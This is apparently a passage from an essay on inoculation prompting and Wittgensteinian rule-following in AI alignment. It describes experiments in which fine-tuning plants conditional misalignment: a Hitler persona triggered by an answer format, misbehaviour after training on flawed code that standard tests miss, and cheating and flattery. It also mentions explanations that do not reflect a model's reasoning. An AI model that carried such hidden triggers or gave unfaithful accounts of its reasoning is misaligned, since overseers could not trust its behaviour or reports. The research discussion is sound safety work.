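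### Does the meaning of the instruction matter?

On one reading of these results, the instruction changes what the examples demonstrate. A Spanish answer to a user who asked for Spanish is an example of doing as asked, so it teaches the model little about how to answer users who didn't ask for it. On another reading, the instruction is only a cue. Training ties the habit of answering in Spanish to those words, or to words that look like them, and the habit weakens when they are absent.

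Several experiments favour the view that an instruction's meaning matters. Models trained on computer code with hidden security flaws can begin to misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by promoting anti-human views. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this by telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors. A very similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors did not work. They also taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. After this, adding "You are Alice" to a set of German answers kept the model from speaking German as Bob. A copy that had never learned about Alice spoke German as Bob too.

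Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better if they made the model show more of the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four comparisons, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But in the coding experiment with Qwen 2, the instructions worked even though none of them made the model cheat before training. An instruction that had no effect on the model seems unlikely to have changed how the model interpreted the examples, unless the model learned to respond to it during training. Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

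Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the cue reading in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a new question asked for that format, models trained in the ordinary way gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

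Researchers trained ten other copies of the model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1 per cent of replies. With the training instruction present, the copies they analysed gave it nearly every time. Both readings fit these results. But the copies also gave the name at substantial rates when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that had learned to do what the instruction asked should not have given the name when told the opposite.

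The effect varied widely. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never gave the name and others gave it up to 90 per cent of the time. A different training instruction suppressed the name completely unless the test used very similar wording. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. When a different model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 later misbehaved in about 22 per cent of its replies to prompts containing the original instruction. This fell to about 12 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself under that instruction, and an instruction with the opposite meaning had no visible effect.

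Explaining the results requires treating the instruction both as a cue and as something with meaning. Its effect depended on whether the model had learned that Alice speaks German, so it was more than a cue. But the opposite instruction also worked as a trigger, which meaning alone cannot explain. Plausibly, the model's existing response to an instruction affects how much it learns from the examples, and what it learns becomes partly attached to the look of the words. This fits learned seeing better than consulting, because the model does not need to restate the instruction to itself.

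Developers can try to teach a model the difference between an instruction and its opposite. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), only the training examples that show the unwanted trait include the instruction. The clean examples have neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that negate the instruction, including some that tell the model not to follow it. This gives the model practice with cases in which similar wording requires different behaviour. The training method may also matter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments in which adding a set of instructions to every test prompt made other models misbehave more but had little effect on models trained with inoculation prompting.

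### Two proposals about alignment

Some philosophers have used Wittgenstein's later work to give advice on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They imagine a powerful system that is told to reduce the number of people with cancer and poisons the water supply, because dead people do not have cancer. Instructions between people also leave room for odd readings, but people seldom misunderstand one another this badly because they share training, social groups and long experience of how others use words.

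Under the proposal, developers should state what they want as precisely as they can, ideally with mathematical precision. This helps but cannot be enough, because even mathematical rules can be applied in unintended ways. Developers should therefore also choose training data and guardrails that reflect the psychological, social and cultural factors that lead people to apply rules in the same way. On this view, only the machine's performance matters, so it need not have the same mental pictures or values as people.

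The advice to work on both the text and the reader fits the experiments well, but the exclusive focus on performance is harder to accept. A model that Dubiński and colleagues had trained on a mixture of harmless examples and flawed code behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when it had to answer in a format that resembled code. Testers who watch only what a model does have to guess which contexts to try, and evidence about what happens inside it could help them choose.

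In a paper that first appeared in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of values can keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. He combines three claims:

- Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, so records of human preferences cannot supply values.
- Human values such as liberty and equality conflict, and no common scale exists on which to weigh them.
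- AI systems change the world in which they operate, so any fixed statement of values will eventually fit it badly.

Spizzirri thinks that each problem gets in the way of solving the others. A developer might deal with conflicting values by listing several goals and leaving open how to rank them. But the system must eventually choose one action, and data about what people prefer cannot determine which ranking is right. The goals may also change in meaning. In Spizzirri's example, a system learns to be "transparent" when this just means explaining its reasoning clearly, but it later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer.

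The point about facts and values does not seem to be an obstacle to following rules. A teacher who shows a child how to add does not derive the rule of addition from facts about what people write. Developers likewise choose values, rather than derive them from facts, and train a model to act on them. Spizzirri expects this reply and says that it only moves the problem, since the choice is itself a value judgement. That is true, but the difficulty is then in choosing good values, which people who write no rules for machines also face.

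The claim about a changing world is stronger. A sentence about consent or transparency can come to cover cases its authors never considered, as the rule about vehicles in the park did when electric bicycles arrived. Such changes should affect a ban on helping to make biological weapons less than a general call for transparency. Spizzirri objects only to specifications that have stopped changing in response to what they govern. A document that its authors revise could in principle escape his objection, though a model already in use keeps its weights until they train a new version.

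### Can written rules guide AI?

Spizzirri remarks that "Be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, because nobody can derive from the two principles which should take priority in a given case. People often go further and argue that written rules cannot guide AI, because no rule determines how it should be applied.

The conclusion also requires the premise that a text can guide a reader only if the text alone settles every application. Signposts are a counterexample to that premise, because walkers who know how to use them still reach the village. Similarly, the inoculation experiments show that adding one sentence can change what a language model learns from thousands of examples.

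The argument would also rule out the alternatives to written rules. Examples do not determine how to handle new cases either, as the pupil who wrote 1004 shows, and neither do ratings. A developer persuaded by the argument would therefore have no reason to replace a written policy with a collection of rated answers, and would have to give up on teaching machines or people anything.

A developer therefore cannot find out what a rule will do just by reading it carefully. Its effect depends on how the model was trained, and the five judges applied the same rules differently. She has to test the wording on the model that will use it, and again whenever she changes models.

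A more serious argument for pessimism is that people can rely on reacting alike to new cases because they have similar natures and upbringings, whereas a language model has a very different history. It may agree with people in every case they test and then differ from them in a case that matters, as some models did when an instruction not to play a character made them play it. This is a good reason not to rely on a written rule alone when the stakes are high, but it applies equally to rules a model has learned from ratings.

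People can at least correct a written rule. After reading the reply about the lease, the company could change its instruction to "Answer in one sentence, but if that would leave out something the tenant needs to know, say so and offer a longer answer". It could then ask the question about March again, along with questions about other leases, and check that the model still defines "sublet" in one sentence.
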